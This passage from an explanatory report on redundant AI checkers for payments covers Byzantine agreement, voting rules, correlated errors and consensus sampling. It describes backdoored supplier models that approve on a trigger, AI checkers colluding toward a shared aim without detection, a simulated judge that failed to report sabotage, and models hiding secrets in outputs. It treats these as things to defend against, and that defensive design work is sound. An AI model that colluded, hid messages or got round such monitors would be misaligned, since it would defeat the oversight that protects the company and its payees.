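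Heiser concludes that a developer should assume a fault exists unless there is conclusive proof that it doesn't, and should assume it has the worst possible effect.

The point about repetition needs a small adjustment for language models, because they can give different answers to the same input. An invoice that deceives two checkers today may deceive only one tomorrow. This variation gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If a forged invoice has a one in five chance of passing the vote, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The threat model should therefore also include a limit on resubmissions.

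The easiest attack to repeat is a tampered input, such as the forged e-mail described earlier. To succeed, it has to corrupt the evidence behind two approvals, and that evidence may be a single document.

Dan Geer, a security specialist, argues in *A Rubicon* that redundancy can make attacks worse. Spare copies are the straightforward remedy when machinery wears out slowly, but they add to the risk when failures come from deliberate opponents, because "redundancy replicates vulnerability to sentient action but not to random events". Geer's remedy for attacks is to have other mechanisms that do the same job but don't fail in the same way. In *It Is Time to Act*, written after a global computer outage in July 2024, Geer (2024) notes that accidents and attacks require much the same cleanup but very different planning.

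*A Rubicon* is about society's dependence on the internet, so its claim needs some care when applied to a vote. A forged invoice that fools one of three identical checkers fools them all, so the extra copies neither help nor hurt. Copies add risk when an attacker needs to reach only one of them. For example, if each checker holds a password for the supplier database, a thief has three places to steal it from.

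Using different checkers forces an attacker to find two flaws instead of one, which is Geer's case for diversity. But it also brings in more suppliers and more code, and the attacker can target the two weakest checkers. Adding a much weaker third checker can therefore leave the company less safe than requiring both good ones to approve.

### One captured checker

A two-out-of-three vote withstands one captured, or compromised, checker as long as the other two are right. In the earlier example, each honest checker independently misses one bad payment in a hundred, so about three in ten thousand get past three honest checkers. If one checker is captured, a bad payment gets through when at least one of the other two misses it. This happens to about two in a hundred bad payments, nearly 70 times as many as with three honest checkers.

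The number f therefore has to include both honest mistakes and captured checkers. To withstand one of each on the same payment, a company needs f = 2, which means five checkers and at least three approvals.

When the checkers report to each other and not to a voter, an attacker who captures one can make it tell one partner "approve" and another "block". This is called a Byzantine fault, after a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In a later note, Lamport says that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem that name.

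Several divisions of an army surround a city. A commanding general sends an order to the lieutenants, who can exchange messages with one another, but any of the generals may be a traitor. The lieutenants need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Lamport and colleagues showed that no procedure can guarantee this for three generals if one may be a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Following the messages in three situations shows why.

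| Message | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor | Lieutenant 1 is the traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | "Attack" | "Attack" | "Retreat" |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Retreat" | "Retreat" |
| Lieutenant 1 to Lieutenant 2 | "The order was attack" | "The order was attack" | "The order was attack" |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | "The order was retreat" | "The order was retreat" | "The order was retreat" |
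| What the conditions demand | Lieutenant 1 attacks | Both do the same | Lieutenant 2 retreats |

When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was to retreat. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages. Lieutenant 1 can't tell the two situations apart, and so has to attack here as well.

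Lieutenant 2 cannot tell who is lying either. If the commander is lying, Lieutenant 2 receives "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 2 would receive the same messages if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, and in that case must retreat. So a lying commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) explains the result intuitively. When two parties accuse each other without proof, the third can't tell which to trust. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, but an earlier paper of theirs proves this result rigorously.

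The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure allowed 3m generals to cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of m generals. A single traitor would control only m parts, so the three could cope with one traitor. Since that is impossible, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what it was. Each then follows the majority of the three versions, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each have two true versions and one false one, so they follow the commander's order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and honestly pass on what they received, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

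Approximate agreement is just as hard as exact agreement, so checkers don't escape the problem by exchanging risk scores. If the lieutenants had a procedure for agreeing on an attack time to within ten minutes, they could also use it to transmit an exact order, with one o'clock standing for "attack" and two o'clock for "retreat".

### When three are enough and when it takes four

In the payment example, the checkers don't have to agree among themselves. Each sends one verdict to the same voter, and a captured checker gains nothing by giving different verdicts to different recipients, because only the voter receives them. At most f of the 2f + 1 verdicts are wrong, so at least f + 1 are correct, which is a majority. For f = 1, this requires three checkers.

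The number of participants needed changes when there is no shared voter. Suppose three companies share a purchasing system, and each runs its own checker and keeps its own record of which payments were approved. None of them accepts a voter run by another, so their checkers must reach the same decision by exchanging messages. One dishonest participant can then leave the other two with conflicting records. If the messages carry no signatures, the companies need a fourth participant to prevent this.

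| Arrangement | Units needed to withstand f faulty ones | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted voter, and faulty units only stop | f + 1 | 2 |
| Trusted voter, and faulty units may return anything | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| No trusted voter, unsigned messages, known limit on delay | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| No trusted voter, signed messages, known limit on delay | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| No trusted voter, signed messages, no known limit on delay | 3f + 1 | 4 |

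A majority vote also assumes that all the sound units received the same input. Lamport and colleagues compare the commander to whatever supplies the input, and the lieutenants to the units that process it. In the payment example, the agent that drafts the payment is the commander. If it sends different drafts to different checkers, the checkers can discover this by comparing copies, but only if they are honest. A designer who suspects both the agent and one checker must plan for two possible traitors, which takes seven participants without signatures. Using a trusted gateway to send every checker the same draft takes far fewer resources.

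Processors connected to the same wire can still receive different inputs, because a faulty device can put out a voltage so close to the threshold that some read it as 0 and others as 1. Similarly, checkers may get different values from the same invoice if each extracts the text with its own software. A safer gateway extracts the amount and account number from the draft once and sends those values to every checker. The values may still be wrong, as Lamport and colleagues acknowledge of their own procedure, which only ensures that all the processors use the same value, even if it is meaningless.

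The low figure of three depends heavily on having a trusted voter. As von Neumann showed, extra copies can't make up for a voter that fails. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) illustrates this with a model of redundant language-model agents. Once the voter in its example fails 5 per cent of the time, the redundant arrangement is no better than its middle-ranked agent, even under the most favourable assumptions.

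Schneider's remedy is to have the client that uses the result count the votes itself. The voter is then part of the client and fails only when the client does, and a failed client could not use a correct result anyway. For payments, the bank could require valid approvals from two separate checkers before it moves any money. Nobody would then have to trust the company's own voter. The company would still have to trust the bank, but it already trusts the bank to hold its money.

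### What signatures change

That arrangement needs signatures, because the bank must be able to tell a checker's approval from a forgery. Signatures also solve the problem of the three generals. A lying lieutenant can no longer claim that a loyal commander ordered a retreat without producing the signed order. If the commander signs both an "attack" and a "retreat" order, the lieutenants exchange the two and have proof of treachery. They then act alike by applying the same fixed rule, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict.

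The kind of signature needed depends on the kind of fault. Against random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying each message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A broken processor then has only a one in P chance of producing the right value by accident. But anyone who can verify such a signature can also work out the secret number, so the scheme is useless against what Lamport and colleagues call a "malicious intelligence", and real cryptography is needed instead.

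Each signature must also be valid for only one message. Otherwise an attacker could reuse last month's signed approval for a supplier on a new payment. To prevent this, the signature should cover a serial number and, for payments, the amount and account.

Signatures don't remove the need for a deadline. Decentralized Thoughts' *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019) shows that if messages can be late by an unknown amount, agreement again takes 3f + 1 participants, even when messages are signed. The others can't wait forever for a participant that hasn't answered, because it may have crashed rather than just be slow. With three participants, they would have to decide after hearing from two, and one of those two could be the liar. A known limit on message delay solves this problem, because a participant that hasn't answered by the deadline must be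 faulty.

A signature does not show that a verdict is correct, because a captured checker signs the attacker's verdict with its own key. Outvoting f captured checkers still takes 2f + 1 checkers in total.

### One supplier behind several checkers

All of these counts treat the checker as the unit that fails, but with AI checkers that unit may be a supplier. Ruan and Zhang consider a provider's model that an attacker has altered in training so that it behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose. In their design, several agents carry out the same high-value task and the system compares their results. If all the agents run on the altered model, the correlation between their errors approaches one, and the comparison is no better than a single check.

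The same model might also score agents' behaviour for anomalies and translate their decisions into the contracts that bind them, so one supplier could weaken those safeguards as well as the comparison. Ruan and Zhang treat this as a different kind of attacker from one who captures a single agent.

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) gives a formula that shows the loss in numbers. Suppose three validators each miss 20 per cent of bad outputs, and a bad output passes only if all three miss it. With correlation ρ, that happens with probability

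0.2³ + ρ(0.2 − 0.2³).

If three validators each miss 20 per cent of bad outputs and their errors are independent, 0.8 per cent of bad outputs pass. At a correlation of one half, 10.4 per cent pass, and at full correlation 20 per cent do, the same as with one validator. A captured supplier is worse still, because the 20 per cent is an average over ordinary bad outputs. An attacker who planted a trigger will use it, and all three validators will then miss the bad output.

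Ruan and Zhang's remedy is to use models from several suppliers. They estimate that with three suppliers, losing one degrades about a third of the diversity among evaluators. These conclusions come from a model of the system, because they haven't directly tested a compromised supplier. They add that removing the risk completely would require suppliers to prove where their weights came from, and that no major supplier offers such proof.

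In a two-out-of-three vote, a supplier whose model runs two of the checkers can release a bad payment alone. If each checker has a different supplier, a captured supplier is no worse than a captured checker. The designer therefore has to count underlying models rather than vendors, and include the agent that drafts the payment. If that agent runs on the same model as one of the checkers, a captured supplier can both write a bad payment and cast the first vote for it.

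### Checkers that coordinate

An outsider caused every deliberate failure discussed so far. AI checkers might also pursue an aim of their own and approve one another's bad outputs to further it. The payment would then pass only if enough checkers to carry the vote shared an aim and managed to act together.

The researcher Eric Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion among AI systems without first making any single system trustworthy. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from an earlier technical report, argues that people wrongly picture advanced AI systems as a unified "them". Collusion is easy when the participants are few and similar, when only some of them need to conspire, when they can communicate freely, and when they meet repeatedly and can observe one another's actions. It becomes hard when a designer reverses these conditions. Engineers have ordinary reasons to do so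 anyway. They use different systems to get better answers, give each only the information its task requires, and add critics, any one of which might expose a deception.

By these criteria, a trio with a majority vote is not especially well protected. It has only three checkers, and two conspirators can outvote an honest third. Requiring all three to approve would let one honest checker defeat the conspiracy, but it would also block more payments. The trio does better on the other criteria, because the payment checkers have narrow tasks and different evidence, and the company can keep them from communicating or remembering earlier payments.

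The main objection is that similar systems may not need to communicate to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both head for the big clock, because each expects the other to think of it. Two models with similar training might likewise recognise a certain kind of payment as one to let through, without communicating. Drexler himself lists similarity and communication as separate conditions, so cutting the channel between checkers deals with only one of them. Some communication may also remain, because every checker reads a draft written by the agent, and an agent with the same training could word it in a way that the checkers recognise.

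A common disposition can be enough to stop a checker from reporting sabotage, as it did with the AI judge that shared the saboteur's objective. But that case was simulated, and because the agent and judge had the same aim, it is weak evidence about models from different developers with different tasks. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* argues that validators share training data and architecture, so diversity lowers their correlation but can't bring it to zero. That argument is about shared mistakes, though, which are a weaker link between checkers than a shared purpose.

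Drexler argues from elementary game theory, not from experiments. An experiment would settle the dispute if it gave isolated models from different developers a chance to let something harmful through, and measured whether they chose the same harmful action more often than their ordinary errors would explain. If they do, Drexler's remedy needs checkers that differ from each other far more than models from different developers do.

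Monitoring checkers in daily use is unlikely to show whether they are colluding. Ruan and Zhang propose to find voting blocs by looking for agents that rank many options in suspiciously similar ways, but concede that a group that coordinates only on high-stakes votes might never be detected. Payment checkers' votes provide even less evidence, because honest checkers also agree on most payments and each verdict is a single "approve" or "block".

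Until there is better evidence, it is safer to assume that any two language models might coordinate. A conventional program that looks up an account number has no aims, so it can't choose to coordinate with them.

### A threat table for the payment

The table applies all this to the original design, in which two vendors' models check the invoice and the supplier record, a conventional program checks the portal, and two approvals release the money.

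| Threat | Example | What must fail for a bad payment to pass | Assumption to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | A model misreads a digit of the account number | Two checkers, on the same payment | Faults in different checkers are independent |
| Design error | Both models use a matching tool that compares only the last four digits | The shared tool | No two checkers share a part that could make both approve |
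| Tampered input | A forged e-mail carries an invoice with a new account number | The invoice and one other source | Nobody updates the supplier record on the strength of an e-mail |
| Captured checker | An attacker controls the portal program | That program and one model's judgement | At most one checker is captured, and the other two are right |
| Captured supplier | A hidden trigger makes a model approve | The supplier alone, if both vendors use its model; otherwise its checker and one more | The two vendors use separately trained models |
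| Coordination | Both models let through payments that serve a shared aim | Both language models | The models have no common aim, or can't recognise a chance to act on it |
| Captured voter or gateway | An attacker rewrites the count or swaps the draft after the vote | The voter or gateway alone | Both are small and well guarded, or the bank verifies signed approvals itself |

The assumption about tampered inputs is easy to break by accident. If a clerk receives the forged e-mail and updates the supplier record to match, two of the three sources now contain the attacker's account number, and the payment passes even though every checker is working properly.

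A fourth or fifth checker would help against random faults and captured checkers. It would do nothing about a captured voter, and little about a shared tool or supplier if the new checker depended on the same one. To address those two risks, the company would do better to spend the money on guarding the voter or removing the shared part.

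## Choosing the rule that turns several verdicts into one decision

After choosing three checkers, a company must decide how many objections should stop a payment. The same checkers can let through 0.1 per cent of bad payments under one rule and 27 per cent under another. The usual formulas for comparing rules understate how often real checkers miss the same bad payment, because they assume errors are independent.

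### When a majority beats a single checker

If three checkers each give a wrong verdict with probability p, von Neumann's formula puts the majority's error rate at 3p² − 2p³. Subtracting that from p shows how much a majority improves on one checker:

p − (3p² − 2p³) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

A majority vote among three independent checkers is wrong less often than a single checker when each checker's error rate, p, is below one half. At one half the vote makes no difference, and above one half it is wrong more often. If each checker errs 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If each errs 40 per cent of the time, the majority is still wrong 35 per cent of the time, which hardly justifies two extra checkers. At 60 per cent, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

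To pass this test, a checker's error rate has to be below one half for bad payments and for good payments separately. If one payment in a thousand is bad, a checker that approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every bad payment. Three independent checkers that each miss 60 per cent of bad payments will miss 65 per cent of them if the majority decides, however rarely they flag good ones. Letting any one checker block a payment would cut that to 22 per cent.

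### Three rules for blocking an output

Now suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones.

| Rule | Bad outputs released | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27.1% | about 0.01% |

If any checker can block an output, a bad output gets through only when all three miss it, which has probability 0.1³, and a good one gets through only when none of them flags it, which has probability 0.95³, or 85.7 per cent. If all three must object, a bad output gets through unless all three catch it, so the miss rate is 1 − 0.9³. If two must object, the majority formula gives both error rates, and this is the only one of the three rules that improves on a single checker for both.

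Lecture slides from Purdue University give a general formula that covers larger panels too. If each of n checkers approves an output with probability a, the probability that at least k approve is

Σ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n.

The rule also has to cover a checker that doesn't answer. With three working checkers, requiring two approvals to release a payment gives the same result as requiring two objections to block it. But if one checker crashes and the other two disagree, the payment has one approval and one objection, so the first rule blocks it and the second releases it.

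### How costs decide between the rules

Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, L the loss from releasing a bad one, and C the cost of blocking a good one. A rule that releases a share m of bad outputs and blocks a share w of good ones has an expected cost per output of

bmL + (1 − b)wC.

Requiring one objection instead of two lowers m by 2.7 percentage points and raises w by 13.5 points. The one-objection rule therefore has the lower expected loss when bL is more than about five times (1 − b)C.

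Suppose one payment in a thousand is bad and each false alarm takes $10 of staff time to sort out. Letting any one checker block a payment is cheapest if a bad payment costs the company more than about $50,000. Requiring all three to object is cheapest only if the loss is below about $290. Between those figures, requiring two objections is cheapest. A company could reasonably use the majority rule for routine invoices and let a single objection stop any invoice above a set limit. An attacker who knows the limit will keep each forged invoice below it, so the limit should apply to a supplier's total over some period.

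The least reliable number in this calculation is usually b, because nobody has counted the unnoticed frauds. If one payment in a hundred is bad, the $50,000 threshold drops to about $5,000.

### Combining answers that are not identical

Some checkers compute an answer instead of judging one, and their answers can differ slightly even when all of them are sound. Suppose three programs convert an invoice into dollars and return $1,250.00, $1,250.40 and $125,000. A voter that looks for identical answers finds no majority. The mean is about $42,500, which is far from all three. The median, or middle value, is $1,250.40. If at most one of three values is wrong, the median stays within the range of the two sound ones, however extreme the wrong one is. An attacker who has captured one program can still choose where in that range the median falls, so the median works well only when the sound programs'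 answers are close together.

A voter can also treat two answers as matching if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. This can produce a chain of matches whose ends do not match each other. With a tolerance of $5, $100 matches $104 and $104 matches $108, but $100 does not match $108. The designer has to decide beforehand which value the voter passes on then.

Other answers come as ranges. Parhami (2007), in *Distributed Interval Voting with Node Failures of Various Types*, points out that a range can mean either that the true value is somewhere inside it or that any value inside it would be acceptable.

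If the ranges express uncertainty about a true value, the correct ones must all overlap, because each contains that value. Suppose three scales put a delivery at 98–104, 101–107 and 110–112 kilograms. The voter sweeps upward from the lowest number, adding one to a counter where a range begins and subtracting one where it ends, until the counter reaches two. It then sweeps down from the highest number in the same way. The sweeps stop at 101 and 104, so the voter returns 101–104 kilograms. A faulty scale that reports far too wide a range does little harm, because its range still overlaps the others, but a range in the wrong place is more serious.

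If the ranges express preferences, honest checkers' ranges might not overlap at all. One checker may accept a discount of 5 to 10 per cent and another 15 to 20 per cent. A captured third checker can then decide the outcome by siding with either. Parhami's rule for this case requires more agreement than a bare majority once several participants may be faulty. Without a trusted voter, withstanding two faulty participants requires seven participants in total, and five of their ranges must overlap.

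Answers in words or code need to be compared by meaning. Two queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can look different but return the same rows. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, test two ways of checking whether an AI-written query answers the user's question. One translates the query back into ordinary language and compares it with the question. The other runs the query on invented data and judges the results. Their methods flagged only 64 per cent of a leading query generator's errors.

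A voter could compare three queries by running them on invented data, but the data must include cases where differing queries return different results. For example, a query for payments "over $100" and one for payments of "$100 or more" return the same rows unless some payment is exactly $100. Asking every checker for fixed fields, such as the amount, currency and account number, is often easier because the voter can compare them exactly.

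Alrashed and colleagues also used their methods to audit three public benchmarks. More than two-thirds of the generator's apparent failures came from mistakes in the benchmarks' answers. A company that measures its checkers against a faulty answer key will put the wrong error rates into all of these formulas.

### Keeping the voter simple

A language model could compare free-text answers, but it might misjudge them, as the chair in Perplexity's Model Council can. Malaiya (2020) notes in a lecture on fault-tolerant computing that a voter can reasonably be assumed perfect only if it is much simpler than the units it judges. A poor voter matters more when the checkers and the rule are better. Suppose the voter wrongly releases 1 per cent of the outputs it should block. If any one checker can block, the share of bad outputs released rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, and the voter causes about nine-tenths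 of the misses.

A simple voter should still record which checker disagreed. According to NASA, the Saturn V computer had a separate circuit for this, called a disagreement detector. Without such a record, a majority vote can hide a broken checker. If one of the three payment checkers gets stuck on "approve", the two-out-of-three rule keeps producing decisions as usual, but it releases 19 per cent of bad payments instead of 2.8 per cent.

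A fixed rule also lets people repeat a decision later. In Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), an account of a small project, five small language models answered questions and cited passages, and a larger model judged whether each passage supported the answer. A fixed rule picked the winner, starting from the answer with the most votes and breaking ties the same way every time. The project saved all the answers and judgements, so it could rerun the choice without calling the models again. The procedure made 91 fixes, introduced 12 new mistakes, and failed one safety test. One weakness was that a passage can support an answer and still be false.

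### When to give no answer

A voter can send a case to a person instead of releasing or blocking it. Suppose it releases a payment on three approvals, blocks it on two or more objections, and sends it to a person when exactly one checker objects. If the person never errs, the company releases only 0.1 per cent of bad payments, as it would if release required unanimous approval, and blocks only 0.7 per cent of good ones, as it would under majority vote.

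But the person has to review 13.5 per cent of all good payments. If one payment in a thousand is bad, only about one in 5,000 of the referred payments will be bad. Someone who has approved thousands of good payments in a row may well approve the bad one too, in which case the extra review achieves very little.

Disagreement is more useful when difficult cases are rare and someone learns from them. In the abstract for the QCon San Francisco talk *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), Datadog engineer Dianhuan Lin observes that when a model changes its answer from one run to the next, the case is usually near a decision boundary, where the evidence is incomplete or the policy is ambiguous. Attackers also search for these boundaries. Lin suggests using each inconsistency to find the next improvement, such as a clearer policy, a corrected label or a specific question for a human expert.

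Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues argue in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a classifier should ideally reject all the answers it would get wrong and no others. They tested nine designs, two of which used voting, on images and tabular data. The designs mainly turned wrong answers into rejections and added few right ones. This helps if the surrounding system can act on a rejection. A car that can't identify a road sign, for instance, can consult GPS data or ask the driver to take over. For the highest accuracy, Khokhar and colleagues recommend recovery blocks over voting. A recovery block tries an alternative when the first answer fails a test.

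In a November 2026 benchmark, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six layers of protection for a system that extracts records and found a similar result for language models. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, did better than paid models.

InfoQ recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. If the first model extracts 800 of 1,000 records correctly, perfect checkers can raise the accuracy of the released records from 80 to 100 per cent, but they can't raise the number of correct records above 800. Improving the extraction, or replacing it with a lookup where possible, would recover more of the other 200 than more voting would.

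### Redoing a draft until enough checkers approve

Withholding a bad draft does less harm if the system can write another. Watts and Sokol call their version of this "repeated checking with regeneration" in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A language model writes a draft, and n checkers judge it separately. If at least k approve, the system releases the draft. Otherwise, the model writes a new one from scratch and the checkers vote again. The checkers are copies of one model with the same prompt, so their verdicts differ only because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

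The simpler of two ways to predict the results needs four measurements: the share of drafts that are bad (b), the chance that a checker approves a good draft, the chance that it approves a bad one, and the cost of a check relative to the cost of a draft (c). The k-out-of-n formula turns the two approval rates into the probability that a good draft passes the vote (G) and the probability that a bad one does (B). Then

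failure rate = bB / (bB + (1 − b)G)

cost per released output = (1 + nc) / (bB + (1 − b)G).

The denominator is the share of all drafts that pass. Dividing the cost of one round by this share accounts for the rounds that end in rejection.

In their first experiment, Watts and Sokol asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, for the positive value of p that makes the two roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by exactly 1. The model almost always found the right answer, 7. A scripted user then insisted the answer was 5, and the model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence couldn't influence them. They approved 73 per cent of correct answers and 21 per cent of wrong ones, and each check cost 29 per cent as much as a draft.

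With three checkers and two required approvals, the formulas predict that out of 1,000 drafts, 68 of the 620 wrong ones and 311 of the 380 correct ones pass. So 18 per cent of the released answers are wrong, at about five times the cost of an unchecked draft. Requiring all three approvals lowers the failure rate to just under 4 per cent but raises the cost to 12 times that of an unchecked draft, because the system throws away so many good drafts. For about the same money, Watts and Sokol predict a failure rate of 0.7 per cent from a larger panel that doesn't have to be unanimous.

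The simple estimate is too optimistic because it treats all bad drafts as equally convincing, when the most convincing ones are the most likely to get through. Watts and Sokol's more careful estimate measures a separate approval rate for each draft in a sample and uses it to calculate that draft's chance of passing. The failure rate is the sum of these chances for the bad drafts divided by the sum for all drafts. Making failures ten times rarer on the maths problem takes an extra 3.8 drafts per answer by the simple estimate and an extra 9.9 by the careful one.

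To test both estimates, Watts and Sokol ran the system with six checkers until it had released 1,000 maths answers. Of these, 15.6 per cent were wrong. The simple estimate had predicted 15.5 per cent and the careful one 17.2 per cent. Each answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked draft, slightly more than either estimate had predicted.

The second experiment used a customer-service chatbot that held a secret employee key. One attack prompt had made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an even older model, reveal information about the key in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, 3.2 per cent of the 1,000 released replies were unsafe, compared with predictions of 2.2 and 4.2 per cent. The checkers rejected 137 replies, one of them wrongly.

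The paper says that four of the six checkers had to approve, but its numbers fit a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, the simple formula predicts failure rates of about 4 per cent for the maths problem and 0.4 per cent for the chatbot. With three, it reproduces the published predictions of 15.5 and 2.2 per cent. The 2,405 drafts needed in the maths experiment also fit three. A designer who copies the stated setting would therefore get a stricter and more expensive rule than the one the experiments seem to have tested.

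The careful estimate puts the cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate at 109 times that of an unchecked draft for the maths problem and 160 times for the chatbot. These figures are unreliable because they extrapolate from at most 100 answers to one maths problem and 50 replies to one attack. Such small samples probably contain none of the rare bad drafts that checkers are especially likely to approve.

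Watts and Sokol prove that failures become exponentially rarer as spending rises, provided that the possible draft with the highest approval rate is safe. If it isn't, more checkers can make things worse. Suppose each checker has a 90 per cent chance of approving a clever wrong answer and a 70 per cent chance of approving a plain correct one. If 80 out of 100 checkers must approve, the wrong answer nearly always passes, while the correct one passes about 2 per cent of the time. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible drafts is enormous.

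The procedure also sets no limit on the number of rounds. If the model can produce only bad drafts for some request, the system keeps trying until one passes. Capping the number of rounds, and abstaining if no draft has passed by then, would prevent this.

### Releasing only what several models could have written

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) builds such a limit into a method for outputs that no checker can judge by inspection. For example, a model can hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture so that no practical inspection will reveal it. The method instead uses the probability that each of several models would produce that exact output.

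The designer chooses the number of models n, the number s that are assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models would have produced that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n.
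4. Release the output with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise return to the first step, and abstain after R rounds.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models would produce an output with probabilities of 8, 10 and 12 in a million, the two smallest average 9 and all three average 10, so the algorithm releases the output 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose a captured model is certain to produce a picture with a hidden card number, while each of the other two has a one in a billion chance of producing it. The algorithm would then release the picture about three times in a billion.

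The guarantee has a short proof. In each round, a given output comes up with a probability equal to the average over all n models. Multiplying this by the ratio in step 3 leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. That can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whatever the other models do. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and over at most R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × the average risk of the s safest models.

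If two safe models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million, the risk over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to list the dangerous outputs beforehand.

If Z is the chance that a single round releases something, the algorithm abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. If two of the three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstention is at most 0.9ᴿ. This limit is 35 per cent for ten rounds and 0.5 per cent for fifty, but fifty rounds also allow five times the risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off between abstention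 and worst-case risk.

Choosing s resembles choosing a blocking rule. If s is 1, a single safe model is enough for the guarantee, but a captured model can make the algorithm abstain every time. If s equals n, the algorithm never abstains and releases the output of a random model, even if that model is captured.

Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts with one round, 23 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12 per cent. The other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Kalai and colleagues describe the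 experiment as a sanity check.

A larger test used random 64-bit strings from two slightly different safe sources and a third source that hid a secret in each string. It confirmed that the method suppresses long secrets much more strongly than short ones. A one-bit secret appears by chance in half of all strings from a safe source, so the method has little basis for rejecting it.

A captured model can still leak some information by influencing which of up to R honest-looking outputs the algorithm releases, or whether it abstains. This leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits per prompt. With four rounds, that is about 2.3 bits, while the card number takes 67 bits. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so in the worst case about thirty prompts could leak the whole number.

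The main obstacle for long texts is too little overlap between the models' outputs. Even harmless models choose different words, and over a long answer the overlap can become so small that the algorithm almost always abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer with hints from larger ones, which would bring the outputs closer together. Short, tightly specified answers overlap more, so the method suits a payment instruction with fixed fields better than a report.

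The guarantee also fails if too few models are safe. An attacker would have to plant a hidden trigger in more than n − s models to get it past the algorithm. But some prompts that break one model's safety rules work on many models, and then agreement among the models makes the unsafe output more likely to pass.

The algorithm also needs the true probabilities. If a captured model reported its own, it could report the same low probability for its doctored picture that the honest models assign to it. The ratio in step 3 would then be 1, and the algorithm would release the picture. A company that relies on this method therefore has to run the models and calculate the probabilities itself, or have someone it trusts do both.

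## Making checkers fail on different cases

The arithmetic of voting assumes that checkers make their mistakes independently. Software engineers have tried to achieve this since 1977, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming. They conjectured that teams writing the same program separately would rarely introduce the same fault.

If that conjecture was right and a vote could remove most of the remaining mistakes, each program could be cheaper and less thoroughly tested than one that had to work alone. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion that companies could buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. By then, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, but no experiment had properly tested whether such programs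 fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program. The program had to use simulated radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 yes-or-no results. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with one another.

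Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

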